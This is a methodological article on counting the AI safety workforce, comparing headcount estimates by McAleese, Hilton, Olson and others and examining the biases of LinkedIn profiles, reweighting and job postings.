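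McAleese offered two reasons for the revisions, a longer list of organizations and the change of back-casting rule. Both posts print founding dates and staff numbers, so it is possible to apply each rule to each list and see which reason matters. For 2016 the results are:

| Technical FTE in 2016 | 2022 list | 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
| Linear rule | 25 | 25 |
| Constant rule | 110 | 108 |

The change of rule accounts for the whole jump. The longer list does not raise the 2016 total, because the few early organizations it adds are small and some of McAleese's estimates for the others fell. The 2016 revision is therefore no evidence that he is undercounting now.

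The commenter's mechanism is still real, and 2022 is a better year to test it on because McAleese counted that year directly. The 143 technical FTE at organizations he later found to have existed by 2022 equal 52% of his count of 277. That is close to the maximum shortfall, because it uses 2025 staff numbers for 2022 and some of these people must already have been counted in his "Other" row. If all 80 people in that row were among the 143, the shortfall would be 23%.

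So the true number in 2022 was probably 25–50% higher than the count, as far as later discoveries can show. The overlap between the 2025 table and the AISafety.com map also suggests an undercount, since it implies that the table had at most 71% of empirical research organizations, though the missing ones are probably smaller than average. If McAleese is missing organizations at the same rate now, the 604 technical FTE should be roughly 750 to 900. Doubling the count seems too much for organizations of this kind. Including academics who do safety research in ordinary university departments could easily double it, but McAleese wasn't trying to count them.

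### Rival counts

Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours, the careers charity, made the most careful alternative estimate. As Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, explained, he wanted FTE spent directly on reducing existential risk. He excluded people still training for such work, and engineers who build AI systems that safety researchers merely happen to use. He made three estimates, each with a 90% interval:

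| Method | Technical | Governance and strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Staff lists in the AI Watch database | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| Adapted from an estimate by Gavin Leech that includes academia | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| Adapted from McAleese's 2022 tables | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |

For the AI Watch method, he worked much as McAleese did, looking at the staff listed at each organization and judging how many FTE worked on the problem. He warned that the database might miss organizations, count people twice or include people who had left. Leech's method started from the share of academic computer science that is relevant to safety, so it included researchers who would not appear on any list of safety organizations. Its estimate of technical people was two to three times as high as those from the other two methods, which supports the CHAI researcher's complaint that such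 lists miss most of academia.

Hilton combined the three estimates using their geometric mean, the cube root of their product. For technical work this is (196 × 580 × 267)^(1/3), or about 312. His published total was 400, with an interval of 200 to 1,000. Its agreement with McAleese's 400 is weaker evidence than it seems, because McAleese's tables are one of the three inputs.

The previous figure from 80,000 Hours was 300, and Hilton stressed that the change came from a better estimate, not a rise in the number of researchers. The older figure took three or four hours of work and the new one about two days. He didn't think more time would help, because the count would still depend on subjective judgements about whom to include.

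Hilton counted supporting roles separately from researchers. He used the ratio of researchers to all staff in AI Watch to estimate about 770 FTE in complementary roles, but the interval of 2 to 2,357 makes that estimate almost uninformative. The OECD manual also distinguishes researchers from technicians and other supporting staff. McAleese's 2025 tables don't make this distinction, and they mix research groups with organizations such as MATS, whose staff mostly run a training programme. Hilton's 400 and McAleese's 1,100 therefore can't be compared to measure growth.

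Between his two counts, McAleese applied the 28% annual growth from his 2022 model to the whole field, in a comment under the forum question *What happened to the 'only 400 people work in AI safety/governance' number* (2024). At that rate, 400 people become about 580 in a year and a half. His new count, eighteen months later, was almost twice that. The increase is far more than hiring can explain and mostly reflects a wider search and a looser definition.

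No full recount for 2026 seems to exist, although a commenter on the 2025 post asked for one. In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) considered only the AI companies and roughly estimated that their safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) counts people by line of research instead of by organization. Its compilers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. For unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model), they estimated 10–50 full-time equivalents. The estimates for different lines can't be added up to get a total, because the same researcher can appear under several. Jacob Steinhardt, for example, is named under both post-training and in-context learning.

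The entry for iterative alignment, which means improving a model's behaviour by adjusting it in response to its output, has more than 500 FTE "in some sense". Most of them work on AI company teams that refine models after their main training. That is nearly as many as McAleese's entire technical total. Whether these people do safety work or ordinary product development depends on how safety work is defined, and can't be determined from a team page.

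## Counting safety staff inside the large AI companies

The AI companies are among the largest employers of safety staff, but outsiders know less about how many they have than about the staff numbers of a ten-person nonprofit. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to its filing for a stock market listing, as cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI nor Google DeepMind publishes a list of staff by team, so a compiler can't sort names by job title, as with the invented institute's 12.

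### Safety work outside the safety team

Even a full staff list would leave hard decisions about whom to count. Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team works on ways to prevent AI systems from causing a catastrophe. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe how much of the company's safety work now happens outside their team. In 2024 the team did much of the work on Google's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models. By 2026 that work had spread across "a huge number of teams". Google's security teams helped build systems that monitor the AI agents Google uses internally. Putting probes (detectors that read a model's internal activity for signs of misuse) into products meant changing many parts of Google's infrastructure. An engineer who spent a month on those changes did safety work, but wouldn't appear on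 any list of safety staff.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. Stephen McAleese acknowledged in the comments that large numbers of staff who sometimes work on safety could raise the effective total significantly. For example, 200 engineers each spending a tenth of their time on safety would add 20 FTE, two-thirds of his total for DeepMind.

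Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an entry in a survey of the field, lists seven safety teams or groups at the company. Some do what most people would call alignment research, such as interpretability and amplified oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves). One assesses risks, and another works on mitigations, which include banning users' accounts and training models to refuse harmful requests. Anyone counting the company's safety staff has to decide whether to include the people who ban accounts.

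At some companies, no single team handles safety. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on their safety practices, Alibaba Cloud splits safety between the team behind its Qwen models and Alibaba's security team. Counting everyone on both teams would greatly overstate the number of safety staff, while leaving both teams out would give a count of zero.

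Counts can also change because companies reorganize. OpenAI set up a Superalignment team in 2023, dissolved it in May 2024 after its two leaders left, and moved the remaining members into other research teams. A count by team name would have shown a large loss of safety staff, though some of those people may have continued similar work. 0dev's *Google moves AI responsibility team out of DeepMind*, a weak source, reports that Google moved its AI Responsibility team to a policy-focused corporate department but let it keep its access to DeepMind's computing resources. Teams working on model behaviour, privacy and security reportedly stayed. Such a move would lower a count for Google DeepMind even if nobody resigned, but would not change a count for Google as a whole.

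### Substitutes for a staff list

A team's own statement of its size is the best evidence available, but such statements are rare and seldom precise. In August 2024, DeepMind's safety researchers reported that their teams had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. Asked how large the AGI alignment and frontier safety teams were, one of the researchers replied that any figure between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundaries. That range excluded people working on the safety of present-day products.

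Later statements have been less useful. Shah and Farquhar gave no staff number in 2026. In *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, the team calls itself small relative to Google and says people are its biggest bottleneck by far, as one would expect of any team that is recruiting.

A compiler can also count the distinct authors on a company's safety papers, as McAleese did for DeepMind in 2022. The result can be too high or too low. Shah and Farquhar report that their team advised more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years, and many people who wrote that work presumably have other employers. The team also writes papers with outside organizations such as Epoch AI, and draws on papers by partner teams at Google. A compiler who doesn't check every author's employer and team will therefore count too many people.

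Unpublished work has the opposite effect. Most of the team's effort in amplified oversight goes into experiments on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a weaker judge. The team hasn't yet published the recent experiments or most of its work on mitigations. Shah and Farquhar say they now focus more on getting safety measures into Google's products, so the number of authors could well fall while the team grows.

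*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* applies a similar idea to whole companies. It goes through every publication on OpenAI's and Anthropic's blogs and in DeepMind's publication index, and works out what share is about safety. That share is a reasonable measure of published output, but it measures staff only if safety researchers publish as often as everyone else. They may well publish more often, because companies keep much of their work on more capable models secret for commercial reasons. If safety researchers published twice as often as their colleagues, a 10% share of publications would correspond to about 5% of the researchers.

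McAleese also used published research agendas as a source for the companies. An agenda shows what a team plans to work on, but not how many researchers work on each topic, which may be one or fifteen. Priorities also change. DeepMind's interpretability researchers shifted most of their effort away from sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into understandable parts, after mainly negative results. Anyone who used an older agenda to divide the staff by topic would have assigned many of them to the wrong one.

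Searching professional profiles for job titles with words like "alignment" or "safeguards" misses many AI safety staff, because OpenAI and Anthropic give a lot of their researchers and engineers the title "member of technical staff", whatever they work on. It also finds people who work on other kinds of safety, such as building or data centre safety.

Former employees know who worked on what, and can speak more freely than a company's press office. Their figures are accurate at best for the day they left. They may also define safety work narrowly, since someone who resigned over long-term risks might not count a colleague who filters harmful requests. Many public accounts of OpenAI's safety staff come from people who resigned in 2024, so they're evidence about that year's teams and shouldn't go into a count for 2026.

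### McAleese's 85 and Olson's 373

McAleese's technical table for September 2025 lists 30 FTE at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 40 at Anthropic, a total of 85. One commenter was surprised by how few technical safety researchers he had given Anthropic and DeepMind, and another thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people by then. McAleese accepted that he could be underestimating companies that had grown so quickly. His non-technical table adds 10 governance staff at OpenAI and 10 at DeepMind, but it has no row for Anthropic, which also has policy staff. xAI isn't in either table, which the Leverhulme employee questioned in a comment on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. For comparison, McAleese gave the UK AI Security Institute 75 FTE across the two tables, nearly as many as Anthropic and DeepMind together.

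Six months later the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson reached a much larger number. Most of her column is behind a paywall, so these figures come from Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. Mentat reports that she counted roughly 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. It also reports about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. According to Mentat, Olson didn't disclose her method or say what counted as a safety role.

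Subtracting the OpenAI and xAI figures from 373 leaves about 170 for Anthropic and DeepMind together:

| | McAleese, technical | McAleese, with governance | Olson, second-hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | 25 | about 200 |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind | 70 | 80 | about 170 |
| xAI | no row | no row | 2 or 3 |
| Total | 85 | 105 | about 373 |

The split in the last column is less certain than the total because Mentat doesn't make clear whether the 200 and the "two or three" are Olson's own figures or come from other reports. If they come from other reports, the subtraction may be wrong.

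Olson's total of 373 is more than four times McAleese's 85. Hiring can't explain most of the gap, because the number of safety staff would have had to double about every three months for six months. Anthropic as a whole has grown very fast for a large employer, from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5.6 times that number 21 months later, but that is only 64% every six months at an even pace.

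It's possible to work out roughly how much is left for definition:

1. Start with McAleese's 85.
2. Use the commenter's 40 for DeepMind instead of 30, which makes 95.
3. Add the 20 governance staff, which makes 115.
4. Assume that all of these teams grew as fast as Anthropic for six months, which makes about 190.

This still leaves more than 180 people. The growth assumption is generous, too, because much of Anthropic's hiring has been in other departments. Anthropic reported that the technical share of its staff fell from 61% to 56% in a year, as sales, finance and recruitment expanded faster (Financial Express, *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*). Epoch AI's *AI lab job postings* found that sales-related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings in about a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's.

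Including the 20 governance staff is also a difference in definition, since McAleese's 85 covers only technical work. Differences in definition and counting errors account for about three-quarters of the gap between 85 and 373 under the most generous estimate of growth, and all of it if there was no growth.

McAleese's figures, corrected and adjusted for growth in this way, come to about 150 for Anthropic and DeepMind, close to the 170 in the last column. For OpenAI they come to about 40, compared with 200 in that column, so nearly all of the unexplained difference is at OpenAI.

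There are two likely reasons for the gap, and the published figures can't show which matters more. One is that the 200 includes people who work on safeguards, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), trust and safety, or policy, while McAleese was looking for full-time research teams. The other is that his 15 was too low. He estimated company staff partly from published agendas and outputs, so a company that published less about its safety research would have got a lower estimate.

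Olson's total of 373 for all safety work at the four companies is not an upper limit either. Arb Research's figure for iterative alignment alone is more than 500 FTE, most of them company staff. Counting those people as safety staff could reasonably give two or three times Olson's number.

The 3.4% can also change for reasons unrelated to safety, because it depends on total headcount. Mentat notes that, three days after Olson's column, OpenAI was reported to be planning to nearly double its workforce in 2026. If it did so and still had 200 safety staff, its safety share would fall by almost half. DeepMind's share could be too low, because some of the people who do its safety work are employed elsewhere in Google and may be missing from the count. Using McAleese's count of 105, the share for the same 11,000 employees would be about 1%.

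### Separating definition from growth

McAleese's and Olson's figures differ in both definition and date, so they can't be used alone to separate growth from the effect of definition. That would require applying one definition at two dates, or two definitions on one date. A breakdown of Olson's 373 by type of work would help most. If about 150 of them did alignment or interpretability research, that number could be compared with McAleese's 85, and the rest would be the effect of a broader definition.

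The DeepMind researchers' figures from 2024 show why growth is easier to measure than size. The researcher who gave the range of 30 to 50 used one arbitrary boundary to calculate growth rates, and expected other boundaries to give similar rates. By those rates, the teams had nearly doubled since the start of 2023, whatever their exact size. The commenter's "40+" for DeepMind in 2025 falls within the 2024 range, so it isn't evidence of growth from 2024 to 2025.

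Reorganizations can distort even this method's results. If a company moves 20 people into a team that the compiler already counts, the count rises although nobody has joined the company. The compiler can catch this by tracking named people as well as teams, and checking whether each newcomer came from outside or from another department. That requires a list of names from the earlier date, which McAleese's tables don't include.

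Companies could settle most of these questions by publishing their own numbers with a stated definition. The Future of Life Institute already sends them a survey, which includes nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams. For the July 2026 edition, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied, and xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. The five that replied also have the five highest safety grades, partly because answering the survey is one of the 37 things the institute grades. The pattern still means that voluntary answers are likely to be missing for the companies with the fewest safety staff. The institute had to rely on public evidence for xAI, and found no evidence of "a meaningful safety team".

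## LinkedIn-style profiles and who is missing from them

AI companies don't publish lists of their safety staff, so a compiler can try to build one from professional profiles, but the search has to pick out a very small group. *The AI Workforce*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, puts LinkedIn's membership at more than one billion. In 2024 LinkedIn classed 7 in every 1,000 members as "AI engineering talent", or about seven million people. Stephen McAleese's 1,100 safety workers would be about one in 6,400 of them. A search that wrongly picked out one in 1,000 of the other AI specialists would return about 7,000 false matches, more than six times the number of people sought.

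### Searching by employer and title

Starting from a list of organizations limits this problem. The compiler searches for each organization's current employees, narrows the results by job title, removes false matches, merges duplicate profiles, and records each remaining person's location, employer, dates and degrees.

Members type in their employers' names themselves, so even a search by employer needs care. Someone at Google DeepMind might enter "Google", "DeepMind" or the full name. Revelio Labs sells workforce data built from online profiles, and its *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025) describes how it gives each employer a single identifier and links the variants to it using names, web addresses, headquarters and founding years. For a hundred or so safety organizations, someone compiling the data can do the same by hand.

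Job titles are hard to classify. For *The Missing Link?* (2024), Berry, Maloney and Neumark collected public profiles of current and former staff at seven employers, including Meta. They found 24,720 different titles among 57,097 positions at Meta. Of those titles, 21,460 appeared only once, so more than a third of the positions had a unique title.

Even common titles often don't show what a person works on. Here are seven invented people at an invented AI company:

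| Title on the profile | Actual work | Does a search for "safety" find them? | Safety staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Researcher | Tests models for deception | Yes | Yes |
| Research Scientist, Alignment | Trains models to be honest | No | Yes |
| Member of Technical Staff | Studies the inner workings of models | No | Yes |
| Research Engineer | Builds tests for dangerous abilities | No | Yes |
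| Member of Technical Staff | Makes training runs faster | No | No |
| Trust and Safety Analyst | Reviews reports of abusive users | Yes | Depends on the definition |
| Environmental Health and Safety Manager | Inspects a data centre | Yes | No |

The search finds three people. One is a safety researcher, one prevents workplace accidents, and the third belongs only if the count includes work on abusive users. The search misses the company's other three safety researchers. Adding "alignment" to the search terms would find one of them, and adding the job titles "Member of Technical Staff" and "Research Engineer" would find the other two. At a real company, those titles would also bring in hundreds of people who do other work.

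A compiler could estimate how many of those hundreds work on safety without identifying them all. Suppose 600 people at the company have one of these two titles. The compiler looks up a random sample of 100 in the author lists of papers and on personal websites, and finds seven who work on safety. The estimate would then be about 42 of the 600, but with a sample this small the true number could be anywhere from about 20 to 80. The method also misses safety staff who have never published anything.

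LinkedIn members list skills separately from their job titles, so researchers can also search by skill. "Responsible AI" was the eighth-fastest-growing AI engineering skill in OECD countries in 2024, according to *The AI Workforce*. Someone who lists it might be an alignment researcher or might write compliance policies for a bank. In *Multidimensional Skills on LinkedIn Profiles*, Dorn, Schoner and colleagues (2025) studied 8.85 million American graduates and found that men and women list nearly equal numbers of skills shortly after graduating, but that women's lists grow more slowly with age. A search by skill would therefore probably miss more women than men in mid-career.

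Organizations that analyze profile data on a large scale sort job titles into standard occupations instead of searching them for keywords. LinkedIn groups its members' titles into about 15,000 occupations, then groups those into about 3,600 broader jobs that ignore seniority. Its examples of AI jobs include machine learning engineer, data scientist and computer vision engineer (*LinkedIn data*). A safety researcher could fall under any of these three, so the categories can show how many AI specialists a country has but not how many work on safety.

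### Removing false matches and duplicates

Some profiles in the results will be fake. Revelio Labs looks for signs such as few connections for the person's seniority, very short jobs, frequent job changes, missing dates, and numbers in the name. These rules suit a database of 100 million profiles better than a search for a few hundred people, because they can also flag a real researcher who is two years out of university and has three short fellowships and few connections. A compiler can check doubtful cases against the employer's team page.

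Some people also have two profiles. Comparing every pair of profiles in a large database would take too much computing, so Revelio Labs first groups profiles that share details such as name, education and work history. It then scores how similar the profiles within each group are and merges those above a threshold. The AI safety field is small enough to find duplicates by sorting the list by name and reading it.

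People can list several jobs at once, which matters in a field with so many fellowships and part-time advisers. Berry and colleagues dropped any job that fell entirely within the dates of another, so a doctoral student who spends a summer on a safety fellowship counts only as a student. That avoids double-counting in a headcount, but it would be the wrong rule for a study of who passes through fellowships.

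Berry and colleagues could classify the highest qualification of 86.9% of the people in their data. The other 13% may have no qualification or may not have listed one, so leaving them out probably makes a workforce look somewhat more educated than it is.

### Countries where few people use LinkedIn

Besides the 40% coverage test described earlier, the methodological note *LinkedIn data* requires a country to have at least ten AI hires in any given month. India fails the coverage test, but the note includes it because of its growing importance in the world economy.

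The note doesn't discuss what the coverage test means for China. China has a labour force of more than 700 million, so 40% would be nearly 300 million profiles, or about a quarter of LinkedIn's worldwide membership. Few people in China use the site, so the country would fall far short of the threshold and could qualify only through an exception like India's. The Chinese researchers who do have profiles are also unlikely to be typical, since they probably include a disproportionate number who studied abroad or work with foreign colleagues. The field maps also list few Chinese institutions, so counts based on the maps and on profiles could agree closely while both miss most of the Chinese researchers.

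Low coverage can make a country's figure too high as well as too low. The OECD measures AI talent concentration by dividing the number of AI specialists on LinkedIn by the number of LinkedIn members in that country, with a note that coverage can affect the result. Suppose two countries each have a million workers, including 5,000 AI specialists who all have profiles. If 90% of workers in the first country and 45% in the second are on LinkedIn, the measured concentrations are 0.56% and 1.1%. *The AI Workforce* gives Israel the highest concentration, at 1.98%, followed by Singapore at 1.64% and Luxembourg at 1.45%. Because these are shares of LinkedIn members, they don't show how much of the ranking comes from differences in who joins.

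In most countries, AI safety would fail the hiring test, which requires ten hires a month. If the field has 1,100 people and grows by a quarter a year, it adds about 23 people a month worldwide, plus replacements for those who leave. The United States would reach ten a month, and the United Kingdom might. In other countries, hiring would be so low that a few new jobs at one organization could double the rate.

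### Jobs and ages that profiles miss

According to Revelio Labs, professional profiles in the United States over-represent white-collar workers, large employers and cities, and under-represent manual workers, small companies and rural areas. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), which uses Revelio's data, adds that technical jobs and younger people are over-represented, and that coverage is thinner outside North America and Europe. In Italy, *Monitoring Gender Gaps via LinkedIn Advertising Estimates* (2023) found that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented on LinkedIn compared with official employment statistics. Young women were over-represented and older women under-represented.

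Most of this helps in counting AI safety staff, who are mostly white-collar, technical and based in cities, but the bias against small employers does not. Revelio Labs drops any company with fewer than five observed profiles, so it would leave out the four-person Buddhism & AI Initiative even if all four had profiles. It also excludes interns, freelancers, self-employed people and full-time students. In McAleese's 2022 count, independent researchers, doctoral students and participants in training programmes made up 80 of the 277 technical researchers. Revelio's rules would remove many of those 80, perhaps more than a quarter of the field at the time.

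Profiles also distort the mix of degrees. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) compared Revelio's profiles with the National Survey of College Graduates, an official US survey, for people who finished their bachelor's degrees in 2013, 2015 and 2017. Profiles typically contained too many business and communications graduates and too few engineering and education graduates. This is consistent with the finding that technical jobs are over-represented, because engineers are more likely to have profiles than the average worker but less likely than other graduates. If safety staff follow the same pattern, a profile count will miss a larger share of their engineers than of their policy and communications staff.

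### Tests against employer and official records

Berry and colleagues ran the most useful test for a compiler because they checked profiles one employer at a time. They bought 112,280 profiles, 78,639 of them for people in the United States, from a company that collects public LinkedIn data. They wanted to know whether profiles could show the racial, ethnic and gender make-up of an employer's staff, which lawyers could use to look for discrimination.

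The American Community Survey, a large official household survey, records people's industry and place of work but not their employer's name. The researchers therefore looked for places where one employer accounted for more than 70% of local employment in its industry and had more than 80% of its own local jobs in that industry. Most survey respondents in that industry and place would then be its employees. Four employers qualified: a nuclear technology company, a county government in Virginia, the operator of the Fermilab physics laboratory and a research corporation in Hawaii.

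The four employers ranked in the same order by share of women in the profiles and in the survey, but the percentages didn't match closely. The shares of Black staff matched reasonably well once the researchers set aside the Hawaiian employer, for which they had few profiles. The Hispanic shares matched poorly. For Meta, the researchers could use the company's own diversity reports, which showed the Black share of staff rising by 2.9 percentage points over several years, compared with 3.1 on LinkedIn. The Hispanic share rose by 2.7 points in the reports and 1.6 on LinkedIn, and LinkedIn also gave a higher Hispanic share than the reports did.

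Some of these mismatches are unrelated to who is on LinkedIn. The researchers inferred race, ethnicity and gender from names and photographs, and a Hispanic surname acquired by marriage would mislead them. They concluded that the data were reliable enough to suggest where to investigate, but were not scientifically valid estimates of a workforce. They also thought profiles worked better for large employers, but acknowledged that they based this on Meta alone. Most AI safety organizations are far smaller than any of the seven employers. The researchers had so few profiles for Fermilab in one year that they advised readers to ignore the comparison.

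They also mention a lawsuit over pay at Oracle. An expert with access to the company's records could match only about 55% of employees to LinkedIn profiles, but the gender pay gap among them was similar to the gap in the full data. So a source that misses nearly half of a workforce can still be accurate about one feature of it, provided the missing people resemble the rest in that respect. The Oracle case didn't require anyone to check whether this was also true of location or education, which matter most for AI safety. Berry and colleagues offer only an informal check on education. As one would expect, they found far higher shares of staff with doctorates at Fermilab, the drug company GSK and the Hawaiian research corporation than at the other employers.

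Revelio Labs compares its monthly changes in employment with those in the US government's payroll survey. Its document gives the correlation as 0.74 in one place and 0.80 in another. This is fairly good evidence that profiles track changes in American employment, but weak evidence about the workforce's composition, since a source could follow every rise and fall while consistently missing the same groups. The document reports 104 million profiles, about 65% of the American workforce, while a Revelio Labs press release claims more than 150 million profiles and 85%. The exclusion of students, freelancers and tiny employers may explain part of the difference.

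LinkedIn also gives advertisers estimates of how many members fit a description, such as women in a certain city and industry. Researchers can use these estimates without opening anyone's profile. *Professional Gender Gaps Across US Cities* (2018) compared gender ratios from the estimates with American labour statistics before using them to study differences between cities, and the Italian study found the estimates a reliable guide to official employment patterns. For AI safety, using them would give the people counted some privacy, but a compiler couldn't remove false matches such as the data centre inspector from the total.

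### Rewritten job histories

Profiles can also mislead about the past, because members can reword jobs they left years ago. Bloom, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Time Travel on Professional Profiles*, reconstructed how 29 million American profiles looked each month from August 2020 to January 2026. They found that 19.7% of members had changed the title or description of a job at least 60 days after leaving it. The median change came more than four years after the person left. The share of members who had made such a change was nearly a third in technology and information, 38% among those under 30, 10% among those aged 60 or over, and 71% among AI product managers.

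People tend to edit their past job descriptions shortly before moving to a new employer, and many add whatever they think employers want. The researchers found that AI terms appeared about 30% more often in descriptions of 2022 jobs on 2026 profiles than they had in 2022. They didn't look for safety terms, but people could easily add those too. Someone who worked on image recognition in 2021 might now describe that job as robustness research because they want to work at a safety nonprofit.

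Using today's profiles to count safety staff in earlier years will probably produce an overcount, because some members reword their old jobs. McAleese assumed that organizations had always been their present size, which also led to overcounting, so agreement between the two methods would not be reassuring. Keeping only well-connected profiles, a common way to exclude fakes, makes the overcount worse, because members with more than 500 connections had reworded old jobs almost three times as often as those with 100 to 200.

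### Reweighting, and why it fails here

Statisticians can correct for uneven coverage if they know the true size of each group. They weight each profile by one divided by the share of the group that has profiles, so people in under-covered groups count for more. In Revelio Labs's examples, each profile counts as 1.1 engineers if 90% of engineers in California have profiles, and as four nurses if only 25% of nurses in Vermont do.

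Suppose a field has 600 people at companies and 400 at universities, and a search finds profiles for 540 of the first group and 100 of the second. Companies then account for 84% of the profiles. With official totals, the compiler can calculate that the search covered 90% of company staff and 25% of university staff. Weighting each company profile by 1.11 and each university profile by 4 brings the companies' share down to its true value of 60%.

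For AI safety, no official body publishes the 600 or the 400. The compiler has only the 540 and the 100, and has to guess the coverage. If we allow the compiler the correct 90% for companies, the answer still depends on the guess for universities:

| Assumed coverage of university researchers | Estimated number | Companies' share of the field |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 86% |
| 50% | 200 | 75% |
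| 25% | 400 | 60% |

The weights add no information in this case because they only turn the compiler's assumption about who is missing into a percentage that looks like a measurement.

Using weights from a larger group, such as all American computer scientists, would help only if safety researchers were as likely as that group to have profiles, which nobody has shown. General surveys are too small to help. The American Community Survey covers about 1% of the population a year, so even if all 1,100 safety workers lived in the United States, it would reach about 11 of them. It would record their occupations and industries, but not whether they worked on AI safety.

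Commercial data companies depend on official totals as well. The Richmond Fed's *Public and Private Labor Market Data* (2026) reports that when a government shutdown stopped the publication of American employment figures in autumn 2025, Revelio Labs estimated that the economy had gained 60,000 jobs in September, while the payroll company ADP reported a loss of 32,000. Without an official figure, users couldn't tell which was closer. People compiling data on AI safety never have an official figure to check theirs against.

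### Using the totals that do exist

Staff totals are available for some individual companies. Revelio Labs scales up its count of profiles at a public company to match the staff number in the company's annual report. A compiler could do the same for Anthropic, whose filing gives about 5,300 employees. Suppose a search finds current profiles for 4,240 of them, or 80%, and 200 of those profiles belong to people in safety. Dividing 200 by 0.8 gives an estimate of 250 safety staff.

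This assumes that safety researchers are as likely to have profiles as salespeople, who have more reason to be on LinkedIn. About 44% of Anthropic's staff are not technical. If all the non-technical staff had profiles, an overall rate of 80% would mean that only 64% of the technical staff did, and the 200 would scale up to about 310. Knowing the company's total headcount limits the error but doesn't remove it.

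The compiler can check profile coverage more closely at small nonprofits with full team pages, for example by looking up each of GovAI's 60 staff by name. If 45 have profiles, coverage is 75%, and the compiler can also see whether the 15 missing people are mostly researchers or operations staff. Repeating this for a dozen organizations would give a usable weight for nonprofits that publish their staff lists, but not for companies or university groups that don't.

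Tracking a training programme's alumni is easier still, because the programme has a list of who took part. Suppose a programme has 100 alumni, and a search finds profiles for 80, of whom 48 now work in AI safety. Reporting this as 60% means assuming that the 20 without profiles work in safety at the same rate. If none of them do, the true share is 48%, and if all of them do, it is 68%. Looking up those 20 people on university pages and in the author lists of papers would narrow the range more than any weighting could.

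## Job postings and hiring announcements

Job postings come from employers, so researchers can use them even when an organization's staff have chosen not to write LinkedIn profiles. A posting shows that the employer wanted to hire, but not how many people already work there or whether anyone got the job.

### What counts as an open job

In its monthly employer survey, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts a job as open only if a specific position exists with work available, the job could start within 30 days, and the employer is actively recruiting from outside. It counts openings on the last business day of the month (a stock) and hires over the whole month (a flow). Careers pages show only openings.

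Some web postings don't advertise a specific vacancy. Epoch AI's *Join us in understanding the path of AI* includes "expression of interest" forms for people who might like to work there. Epoch doesn't check the applications regularly, but gets in touch if a suitable position opens. Ordinary postings are hard to interpret too. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) warn in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* that a single "Research Engineer" listing might bring one hire, ten or none. A team with 20 open roles could be large and growing, or might not exist yet.

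The number of openings on a given day also depends on how long each one stays open:

openings on a typical day = roles posted per month × months each role stays open

If the invented institute posts two roles a month and takes a month to fill each one, two are open on a typical day. If it takes six months, 12 are open. Its careers page then makes it look as if it is growing six times as fast, although it hires two people a month in both cases.

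### Eight organizations on one day

AIS Hiring Snapshot found 69 openings on 17 June 2026, all from the eight organizations whose hiring software publishes a feed that a program can read. Goodfire had 24, the Center for AI Safety 15, Apollo Research 12, the UK AI Security Institute 6, Epoch AI 5 and METR 3. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, and Eleos AI, which studies the welfare of AI systems, had 2 each.

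These numbers have little to do with the size of the organizations. Here are four of the eight next to their staff numbers in Stephen McAleese's tables from nine months earlier:

| Organization | Staff (FTE), September 2025 | Open roles, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 75 | 6 |
| METR | 31 | 3 |
| Goodfire | 29 | 24 |
| Apollo Research | 19 | 12 |

METR and Goodfire were about the same size, but Goodfire had eight times as many openings. Estimating staff numbers from openings would give Goodfire four times as many safety staff as the UK institute, even though the institute was more than twice Goodfire's size.

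AIS Hiring Snapshot focuses mainly on how senior the jobs are, and its *Method & limitations* (2026) gives the rules for classifying them. A program first searches the job title for entry-level words, such as "intern", "fellow", "junior" and "apprentice", and senior ones, such as "senior", "staff", "principal", "lead", "head", "director", "manager" and "founding". Titles with neither, such as "Research Engineer", stay unspecified. The program then searches the description for the smallest stated minimum of the form "N+ years" of experience, ignoring other mentions of years, such as the length of a visa. A role counts as open to early-career applicants if its title has an entry-level word or its stated minimum is two years or less.

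By these rules, 32 roles (46%) have explicitly senior titles and four (6%) are open to early-career applicants. Only 11 roles list a minimum number of years of experience, and the median minimum is four.

The rules are public, so readers can check where they might misclassify jobs. Unless the code makes an exception, "staff" would also match "member of technical staff", which some AI companies use for people at many levels. A "research fellow" at a policy institute may be an experienced employee, but the rules would treat the job as entry-level. About half of the 69 titles have neither kind of word. Some of those jobs are probably open to beginners, so 6% is closer to a minimum than an estimate. AIS Hiring Snapshot argues that its figures understate how hard it is for beginners to get in, since employers fill many senior jobs without advertising them. Both effects are plausible, and postings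 can't show which is larger.

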